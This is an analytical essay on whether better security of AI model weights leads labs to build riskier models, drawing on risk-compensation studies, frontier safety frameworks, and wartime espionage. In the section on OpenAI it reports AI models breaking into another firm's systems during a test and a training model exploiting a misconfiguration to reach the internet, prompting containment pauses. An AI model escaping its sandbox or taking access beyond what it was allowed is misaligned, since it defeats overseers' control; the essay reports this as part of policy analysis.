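One of the laboratory studies also measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't involved. They stood at about the same distance from a person in a mask, and further away from a person without one. It seems that seeing a bare face made people more careful, while seeing a mask had little effect. This explanation differs from false security and would call for a different remedy, but the size of the offset is the same because people still stood closer to a person in a mask.

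Two papers on face masks have opposite findings. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn but risk compensation is at best partial* found that people kept less distance when a mask was worn, though this offset at most part of the mask's protection. The Dutch study *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* found no such effect. The first paper also distinguishes risk compensation, in which a behaviour that reduces a danger prompts another that increases it, from Wilde's stronger claim that people defend a preferred level of risk.

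People may respond differently to an official order to wear masks than to wearing a mask. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared phone location data before and after American states and counties ordered people to wear masks. People subject to the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home on average and made more visits to some businesses, especially restaurants. Restaurant visits are particularly risky because people take their masks off to eat, so diners, like Peltzman's pedestrians, are exposed to a danger that the safety measure doesn't cover. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the orders increased or reduced transmission overall.

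Research on bicycle helmets is just as divided. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a 2023 Israeli paper, cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. It also cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of any harmful effect.

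In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking and sensation-seeking, although the helmet could not have protected them from anything in the tasks. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind. This isn't risk compensation in the economist's sense, because participants weren't weighing a smaller danger against a larger reward. If the effect is real, it is closer to complacency, and it probably matters little to a company's decision to train a model, which involves many people over many months.

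### Computer users

Information security is closer to the subject, but risk compensation is unusually hard to study there. In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Nicolas Christin and colleagues offered people money to download and run a program on their home computers without telling them what it did. Of those who saw the offer, 22% ran the program when it paid one cent and 43% when it paid a dollar. As the payment rose, more of the people who ran it understood the danger.

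The experiment varied the reward but not the protection, so it measures how small a reward people will accept for taking a risk and provides little evidence on whether protection makes them accept more risk. Christin and colleagues noticed that participants with security software were slightly more likely to have malicious software on their machines. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if people tended to install security software after an infection, or if people who download a lot of programs have more need of it.

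In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Karen Renaud and Merrill Warkentin (2017) discuss the difficulty of measuring risk compensation in computer security. To confirm Wilde's theory, researchers have to make people feel more secure and then see whether they take more real risks, but research ethics limits how much harm they can expose participants to. The outcome is also harder to observe than on the road. Researchers can measure a driver's speed from a bridge with a radar gun, but careless computing happens in private, and the damage may appear months later or never be discovered. AI labs are even harder to observe than home users because their defences and most important decisions are confidential.

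Two studies mentioned by Millest and colleagues show how easily a survey could mislead. Students at two American universities who took more Covid tests also went to more risky events, and those who thought testing made them safer went to the most. This may not be compensation, because students with busy social lives have more reason to get tested. In a separate randomised trial of antibody tests, receiving the results made no significant difference to how careful people were.

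### A race for money

The experiment closest to AI development varied the danger directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

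The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. The last column of this table shows that chance, calculated from each group's average share of Unsafe choices.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with that share |
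|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

In the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each over a race of average length, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 each. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4. In practice, people in this group chose Unsafe more than half the time.

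Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants weren't. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than the other two, but the experimenters added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between groups was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

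If we take the difference at face value, we can read the table from the bottom up, as if a safety measure had cut the maximum risk from 90% to 10%. If people had kept choosing Unsafe 56.4% of the time, a typical winner's risk would have fallen from 50.8% to 5.6%. They chose it slightly more often, so the risk fell to 6.4%, and the change in behavior offset less than 2% of the expected reduction.

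That figure makes the safety measure look better than it should, because the game left little room for a large offset. Even if everyone in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe in every round, the risk would have been only 10% and the offset just under a tenth. A real lab has no such ceiling, since it can always try to build something more dangerous. The choices themselves are better evidence, because the rate at which people took the unsafe option differed by less than eight percentage points despite a ninefold difference in danger.

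People who barely respond to danger have little caution to give up when the danger falls, so the experiment supports the restraint objection.

Participants did respond to each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for an effect of position in the race, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being further ahead was instead estimated to make another Unsafe choice more likely. The experimenters had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

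If labs imitate each other, the restraint objection is slightly weaker. Most labs might not speed up when their own security improves, but if one did, the others might follow to stay competitive. Measuring how each lab responds to its own security would miss most of that effect.

Executives may also be more sensitive to risk than the participants were. The participants' bonus could not exceed £5, and they saw the danger only as a percentage on a screen. NASCAR drivers face a danger they know well and that can kill them, and they do seem to respond when it shrinks. The stakes of a theft that might end a company's lead are somewhere between those of the experiment and those of a race. The experiment also left out harm to other people, so it didn't test whether participants would have been more careful if the public had been at risk.

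### Hedlund's four conditions at a frontier developer

The size of the offset varies so much that it would help to know what it depends on. In a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in New Delhi in 2000, James Hedlund described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" extra safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions that make this more likely: people can see the safety measure, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behavior, and have enough control over the situation to do so.

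**Visibility.** Some weight security is easy to notice. If a lab cut its development network off from the internet, as the draft SL5 standard would require, every engineer would know within a day, while software that watches for unusual data transfers might go unnoticed by nearly everyone. But risk compensation depends mainly on the executives who decide which models to train and release, and they will usually have approved the security budget. They are likely to know that protection has improved, even if they don't know exactly what it protects against.

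**Effect.** Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, but lab staff cannot feel theft becoming less likely, because a month without a theft feels the same under good or bad security, and the same as a month with an unnoticed theft. Staff do feel the inconvenience of security, such as having to carry data between secure enclaves on encrypted drives. Security that slows the work may even reduce risk-taking a little by delaying the next model. Any sense of being safer has to come from reports, audits and claims about security levels, so a lab is less likely than a driver to compensate by reflex but more easily misled by an inaccurate report.

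**Motive.** The restraint objection applies here, since a lab meets this condition only for models that it was holding back for fear of theft.

The reason a lab improved its security may also matter. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study of delivery drivers in which one group chose its own safety target. Both groups met the target, but the drivers who had chosen it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues think that a sense of choice makes safe behaviour spread, which is the opposite of risk compensation. They cite a similar pattern from early in the pandemic, when people who wore masks outdoors without being required to also kept a greater distance from others. The mask example could reflect that cautious people do both. The delivery drivers are better evidence, although their driving habits are very different from a company's decisions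 about what to build. If the finding applies to labs, one that chose its own security measures would be less likely to compensate than one that was ordered to adopt the same measures.

**Control** is the easiest condition to satisfy. A lab decides what to train, how much to test it and when to release it, with more freedom than a driver has in traffic. Limited computing power reduces that freedom, as would a legal cap on capability. Without these constraints, a lab that wanted to respond to extra safety with a riskier model usually could.

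Motive matters most of the four, because visibility and control make no difference to a lab that has nothing it wants to do differently.

### From people to companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, and companies differ from them in ways that could make risk compensation larger or smaller. Peltzman's theory assumed a completely rational driver, who would notice a change in the danger and work out how much faster to go. Few real drivers do this. A company with a security team, a finance department and a board is closer to that ideal, so it might respond to an improvement that an individual would not notice. Companies can also write their response into a plan, whereas drivers speed up gradually out of habit.

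A driver both feels the brakes and presses the accelerator, but in a company the people who understand the security rarely choose the next model. The board may therefore hear that the weights are secure without hearing which attackers they are protected from. Studies of individuals can't measure how often this happens.

None of these studies measured how an AI developer responds to better security. To measure this, a researcher would need to know when a lab's new controls took effect and which models it approved or shelved before and after, and would need a similar lab without the controls for comparison. Few outsiders have access to such records. Even with them, the comparison would be difficult, because labs strengthen security as their models become more valuable and dangerous. Security and risk would therefore rise together whether or not one caused the other, as with the students' Covid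 tests and parties.

A lab's stated reasons would be more informative than the timing alone. If a lab had written that it was withholding a model until the lab's security reached a certain level, and then released the model once it did, the security upgrade would clearly have led to the release. Whether that is a downside of the upgrade depends on whether the new security was good enough for that model.

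## Do security standards in safety frameworks permit riskier models?

Frontier safety frameworks, which make some models wait for better protection, come close to being the written record that would show whether better security leads to riskier models. They work in four steps:

1. The company tests a model and judges whether it has reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
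2. The framework ties that threshold to a security standard.
3. Someone attests that the company meets the standard.
4. The company goes ahead with training, using or releasing the model.

Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, so its policy called for ASL-3, the standard for protecting against criminals and untargeted state attacks. Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place and released the model.

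Frameworks like these permit more dangerous models by design. Under OpenAI's first framework, a draft from 2023, the company rated each model's danger before and after counting its safeguards. It could develop a model further only if the second rating was "high" or below, so it could continue with a model rated "critical" before safeguards if the safeguards lowered the rating enough. This is acceptable if the safeguards are strong enough for the model, but a company may meet a weak standard and treat that as permission to continue.

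### A gate or a licence

A security standard restrains a company if the company stops work until it meets the standard. A weak standard can have the opposite effect if meeting it justifies work that people would otherwise have questioned. A standard may also make no difference, because competition leads the company to go ahead whatever its security.

Suppose a developer is considering building a risky new model. A thief would have a 40% chance of stealing it under the developer's present security, and a 30% chance once the developer met the standard. The table shows the chance that the developer builds the model and it is then stolen.

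| How the standard works | No standard | With the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% × 40% = 40% | 100% × 30% = 30% |
| Licence | 60% × 40% = 24% | 95% × 30% = 28.5% |
| No effect, because of competition | 100% × 40% = 40% | 100% × 40% = 40% |

In the first row, the developer would build the model anyway, and the standard makes it wait for better security. In the second, the board has doubts and is only 60% likely to approve the model, but a certificate that the company meets the standard raises this to 95%. The model becomes harder to steal, but the overall risk rises because the model is much more likely to be built. To keep the risk from rising, the standard would have to cut the chance of theft to about 25%. In the third row, the developer builds the model before it meets the standard. Better security would still help, but something other than the standard would have to prompt it.

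The same security standard can both delay a riskier model and permit it. A developer might hold a model back for two months to meet the standard, then stop discussing the attackers it doesn't cover.

The most obvious evidence is what a company does when it fails to meet its security standard. If it postpones the model, the standard is constraining it. If it relaxes the standard instead, it seems to be treating the standard as permission to proceed, though it may also have found that it drafted a requirement badly. A record without delays is weak evidence, because the company may have prepared in time.

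It would also help to know how the company chose the standard. A standard that acts as a gate should reflect who would want to steal the model and how much harm they could do with it, whereas one that acts as a licence is likely to reflect what the security team can already manage. Minutes of the meetings at which executives approved a model would be the best evidence, because they would show whether anybody asked about attackers the standard leaves out and whether the others treated the certificate as an answer. Companies don't publish such minutes, so the public evidence is mostly policy texts, the dates they changed, and the recollections of people involved.

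### What waits, and who decides

The three leading companies' frameworks differ in how much they make conditional on security, but under all three, the company judges its own security.

| Framework | What waits for adequate security | Who decides that it is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Development and deployment of "highly capable" models, but only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
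| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at the High threshold; development as well at the Critical threshold | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, mid-2025 | Nothing for certain, since the security levels are recommendations | The company |

Whether a standard applies before release matters a great deal for theft, because a thief can steal a model that the company never sells. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep some new models inside the labs. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic said keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risks.

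OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", for models that reach its upper threshold, Critical. For models that reach only the lower threshold, High, it requires safeguards before release. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for biological or chemical ability also triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical rating would require.

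OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and then publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a security level for each threshold, from about SL2 up to about SL4 for AI that can do AI research with little human involvement. The company presents these levels as advice to the whole industry and says that whether it adopts them itself may depend on what other developers do.

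The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The gap between plans and recommendations is wider for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic thinks a developer of such a model would probably need security of roughly SL4. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" security research, but does not promise to reach SL4 before training the model.

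Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development may follow. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway. In some cases, an outside reviewer must examine the report on a highly capable model. But the reviewer has 30 days to comment and may finish after the company has decided, so the review informs the public but doesn't restrain development.

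A company can also avoid a framework's requirements by deciding that a model has not reached the threshold that triggers them. According to Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (2026), the company judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It said this was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, which suggests that it was not using the judgement to avoid work. A less careful company could make the same judgement and not publish such a report.

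### Anthropic narrows its standard

The best-known evidence for the view that security standards permit riskier models is a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). On 14 May 2025, Anthropic expanded the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard did not require it to stop. The list had included only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version covered all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", including employees who could obtain access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4.

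Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. At the weapons threshold, the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unrestricted model, which they are more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Anthropic thought relatively few employees could steal the weights, and that they added little to this danger. At the threshold for automating AI research, it was worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

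The first reason is sensible for a model whose main danger is helping amateurs. If theft adds little to the harm, an expensive defence against employees may not be worthwhile, and security requirements should be no stricter than the model needs. But critics replied that thieves might want the model for another purpose and then let it spread. They also pointed out that ASL-3 had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, including some that could speed up AI research considerably. A rival could gain a great deal from stealing one of those.

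Leaving insiders out of the new standard also weakens protection against outsiders, since criminals often break in by hacking an employee's computer and using that employee's access. And engineers lose a simple way to judge their company's security, which is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves. Under the new standard, the company's security might be acceptable even if they could.

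Anthropic weakened the standard and released the model without delay, as the licence reading would predict. But it might have sincerely concluded that a requirement was unnecessary while preparing to apply the standard for the first time. It would help to know when Anthropic first decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, when somebody proposed the new footnote, and what the company would have done without it. It is disputed whether Anthropic had met the older, stricter standard. If it had not, then without the footnote it might have added temporary controls, postponed the release, or released the model in breach of its own policy. The weaker standard permitted a riskier model only if Anthropic would otherwise have postponed the release. Even one of the sharpest critics thought that a period of lower security for Opus 4 was not a very big deal.

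The change also fits poorly with the competition reading. If nothing at Anthropic depended on the standard, the company had little reason to amend a footnote before announcing that it met the standard. The policy also seems to have improved Anthropic's security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, credits the policy with prompting a concerted effort to reach ASL-3, especially by limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. The standard probably required Anthropic to have some controls in place before proceeding, but allowed it to proceed despite the risk from insiders.

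### Protection against states, or a pause

A promise of future security can also permit riskier models. Anthropic's older policy would have required more dangerous models to meet a further standard, ASL-4. The company expected ASL-4 to protect weights against states but had not yet worked out the details. A commenter on the 2026 policy recalls Anthropic employees saying at several events that the company was aiming for this protection and was ready to pause if it failed. The commenter told them that no company could keep out state hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. By the commenter's account, nearly everyone at the company who heard this warning dismissed it.

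The commenter also describes a recurring conversation. Someone would say that it was important to beat China to powerful AI. The commenter would answer that China would steal the weights, and the other person would reply that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If people reasoned this way, the promise made it easier to support building powerful models years before the security existed, without anyone having to attest to anything.

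This is the recollection of one long-standing critic, who gives no figures and does not suggest that the people in these conversations were deciding which models to train. But the public record supports part of it. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the policy online by writing that its security conditions "could trigger a pause all on their own". When critics reminded him of this in 2026, he replied that he had been describing the text at the time, which had since changed. He also said that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become very unlikely.

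Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. He also reported that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise at about the time it was becoming hard to keep. Anyone who had accepted its earlier models because they expected ASL-4 to be ready for the later ones had relied on security that was never put in place.

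This is better evidence of a licence than the footnote, because people apparently used the promise to answer an objection. There is no sign that the promise changed a decision about any particular model. It may have affected who was willing to work at Anthropic or speak well of the company, which would be harder to trace.

### OpenAI stops work

OpenAI provided the clearest example of a gate in August 2026. In July, its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. A model with that rating can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training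 for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed to pausing under its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI held back internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a wider slowdown. According to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

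Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other workloads also remained paused until staff had moved them to upgraded environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Resumption therefore depended on better protection, as it should under a security gate. Fortune reports that the new controls increased the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

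These measures were mainly meant to contain the models rather than to stop thieves. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes tighter sandboxes, network access and permissions, which would help keep a model from getting out. They also make it harder for an intruder to copy the weights, and the new monitoring looks for data theft among other things. But OpenAI had just seen its own models attack another firm, which is a more immediate reason to stop than fear of a theft it might never notice. The pause shows that OpenAI will hold back work to contain its models, but only suggests that it would do so to prevent theft.

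OpenAI also wrote much of the standard as it went along. In 2025 it left open what a Critical rating would require, and it decided only once it had a model that might receive one, when it added requirements and delayed work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the whole framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Anthropic had also revised its standard just as a model arrived that needed it, but it removed a requirement and did not delay work.

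OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, its first model to receive that rating, and described the stronger safeguards the rating required. It began releasing the model two days later. The same framework delayed Astra and then allowed its release. Whether the framework let OpenAI take more risk depends on how good the new safeguards were, and OpenAI itself decided they were good enough.

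*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's account of an incident on 20 September, weeks after its August security upgrade. A model in training exploited a remaining misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not treat the upgrade as permission to continue, since it might otherwise have patched the flaw and carried on. The second halt is therefore better evidence of a working gate than the first, which followed an attack on another company and took place under public scrutiny.

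OpenAI later postponed its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release. IT之家 notes that employees can give a model in internal use access to the company's code and infrastructure, which increases the risk. A mistaken judgement at the first stage could do a lot of harm before anyone considered releasing the model.

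### If competition decides

Anthropic's 2026 policy is the best evidence that security standards may have little effect on which models a company builds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that general commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

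Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a company that stops alone may not reduce it. If careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in the words of the current policy. The careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

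This is plausible as a forecast about competition, but less convincing as a reason to set lower security goals, since a company can improve security without stopping development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thought that Anthropic should at least try very hard to do what it believes everyone should have to do, and did not expect the new framework to make that happen. But the strongest security is slow and expensive. A developer that cut its research network off from the internet while its rivals did not would fall behind, and it could not check whether they had done the same, because labs keep their defences secret.

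Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy weakens the security requirement, but this also makes it harder to treat meeting the requirement as permission to train a riskier model. If Anthropic would train a model with or without SL4 security, then reaching SL4 cannot be what permits the model. The policy also makes it harder to use a security certificate to avoid questions, because Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months that describes the remaining danger, including any that it considers serious in absolute terms, and explains why the benefits justify it. The report's value depends on the company's candour, but a board that reads it has less excuse for thinking that the weights are safe from everyone.

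The policy still requires Anthropic to delay highly capable models under some conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case for theirs, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to catch up but won't necessarily delay its models to do so. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

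These conditions closely match the restraint objection. While a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic can go ahead with the security it has, so an upgrade doesn't let it proceed any sooner. If Anthropic had a six-month lead, it would be holding a model back partly for fear of theft, and better security would let it proceed sooner. Even then, if Anthropic judged its own case honestly, the model would first have to meet a demanding standard.

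Competition has not always stopped companies from waiting. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its September halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it called for shared standards so that cautious labs would not lose ground. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down. He also thinks competition can raise standards, because talented people prefer to join companies with responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too.

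Competition seems to limit how long a company will wait. OpenAI's two halts lasted two weeks and 11 days. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the early training of its next model. By contrast, RAND's SL3 controls take six to twelve months, and SL5 is not expected to be an option before 2028. A company that will wait for weeks can finish an upgrade that is nearly complete. If the upgrade would take years, the company has to start it long before the model exists or relax the standard, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to protect against states.

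Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to set up new computing systems that should make the weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said that no particular security or safety risk had prompted it. Training is now due to start in January 2027. If the new systems are late and Anthropic waits for them, weight security will have been a condition for starting training, even though no rule required it. If training starts on schedule without them, the delay will have been a fixed period for extra work, and the start of training will not have depended on security.

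## How did past organisations miss that their secrets were being stolen?

In the best-documented cases, the victims noticed that something was wrong and then found an innocent explanation. During the Second World War, German naval officers asked several times whether the Allies were reading messages sent with their Enigma cipher machine, and each time decided that they weren't. When Soviet ships kept turning up at US Navy exercises, the Navy blamed careless talk, while one of its communications specialists was selling its cipher keys. Security officers on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, knew that Soviet agents were after its secrets but mostly watched the wrong people.

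Nothing went missing in any of these cases, just as nothing would if someone copied a model's weights. The owners could learn of the theft only from an informer, a mistake by the thief, or the thief's later behaviour.

### Enigma passes every inquiry

The German Enigma machine scrambled each letter of a message through a set of rotating wheels and a plugboard. Its settings changed often, and each armed service had its own. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, the American naval officer Esmond Smith (1997) thinks the German Navy had good reason to feel secure, since it also put parts of some messages into code before enciphering them. But Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma messages before the war, and shared their methods with Britain in 1939. By spring 1941, the British were reading orders to German submarines with the help of captured equipment and key lists.

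That September, Admiral Karl Dönitz noticed that Allied convoys were starting to avoid his U-boats. The Naval War Staff assured him that nobody had broken the cipher. Nine days later, he learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a remote meeting point in the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that "either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved". The inquiry that followed examined four clues, according to the Naval Submarine League's digest of a study by the historian Timothy Mulligan.

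| Clue | The staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message placed U-boats in the South Atlantic while they were still on their way there in radio silence | They had used their radios off Spain, and one had sunk a tanker |
| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point | A real trap would have used more than one submarine, so it was probably scouting |
| The British had captured a U-boat, and probably its Enigma machine | The crew had time to destroy the code books, and the settings changed daily |
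| British orders to shipping seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols | Sightings, direction-finding and good staff work could account for this |

Each explanation was reasonable, and the British had worked to make it so by inventing a cover story for every operation based on a decrypted message. But the staff considered the clues one at a time, and the cipher was safe only if all four explanations were right. If each explanation had been 70% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would have been 24%. The true chance was higher, because good British direction-finding could explain several clues at once, but the four explanations were still weaker evidence that the cipher was safe than they seemed.

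The staff concluded on 24 October that the cipher was secure. By then, British codebreakers were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all 15 Allied convoys that month evaded the patrol lines.

The inquiry led the staff to give fewer commands access to U-boat messages and to treat a planned change to a new cipher, Triton, as more urgent. Triton shut the Allies out for about ten months in 1942. According to a longer version of Smith's article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the change seems to have been routine, since German messages had mentioned it months before Dönitz became suspicious. Germany had therefore cut off the Allies' access without knowing they had it, and didn't notice when they regained it in December 1942.

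Dönitz raised the question again in February 1943, and the staff again judged the ciphers safe. After disastrous losses in May, he blamed Allied radar. *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified study by Joseph Meyer for America's National Security Agency (NSA), describes two much stronger warnings that August. Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous between the 3rd and the 11th, and a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading U-boat orders. The naval command considered whether its ciphers had been broken but preferred to blame radar and treason. In March 1944, after another attack on a rendezvous, direction-finding was again the accepted explanation.

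The British were still breaking German naval Enigma when Germany surrendered. Codes and Ciphers' *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* lists only two days after early August 1941 on which they failed to break the main home-waters cipher. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) reports that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until the British government announced it in 1974.

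### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had fences, guards, background checks and, at the Los Alamos laboratory, censors who read the mail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied above all on compartmentalization, which meant telling people only what their jobs required. The scientists at Los Alamos needed to talk more freely because the parts of a bomb have to work together, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they be allowed to.

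Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with a British team, joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in 1944. He had been passing British research to Soviet intelligence since 1941. The British security service, MI5, had reports that he was a communist, but one of the earliest was easy to discount because it came from a Nazi consul, and Britain needed physicists. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, accepted the British clearance. American security officers had evidence of Soviet spying in 1943, but it concerned scientists at Berkeley, and they concentrated on suspects there.

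In June 1945, Fuchs gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, about six weeks before its first test. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, were also passing secrets from Los Alamos. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, so Soviet intelligence could check one man's reports against the other's.

A Soviet cipher clerk defected in Ottawa in September 1945 and exposed another atomic spy, the British physicist Alan Nunn May. Fuchs remained free and went on to lead theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In 1947 he attended a conference at which Britain, Canada and the United States discussed which wartime atomic secrets to release. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 from old Soviet messages. They could read the messages because the Soviets had reused pages of a cipher that is unbreakable if each page is used only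 once. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme range from very little to about three years. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that the spies it knew of had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, is more doubtful that espionage saved much time. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, distrusted the stolen information and used it largely to check his own scientists, who had to redo much of the work.

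The main disagreement is about what was holding the Soviet programme back. It was short of uranium, which it needed to build a bomb of any design. Suppose that designing a bomb takes three years and producing the plutonium takes four, and that both start together. A stolen design then saves no time. If producing the plutonium takes only two years, the same theft saves up to a year. The design also saved the Soviets from pursuing mistaken approaches, and historians can only guess how many they would otherwise have tried. In the 1990s, Soviet physicists and intelligence veterans were still arguing over who deserved the credit. The physicists could point out that their own design, tested in 1951, was lighter and more powerful than the American one they had copied.

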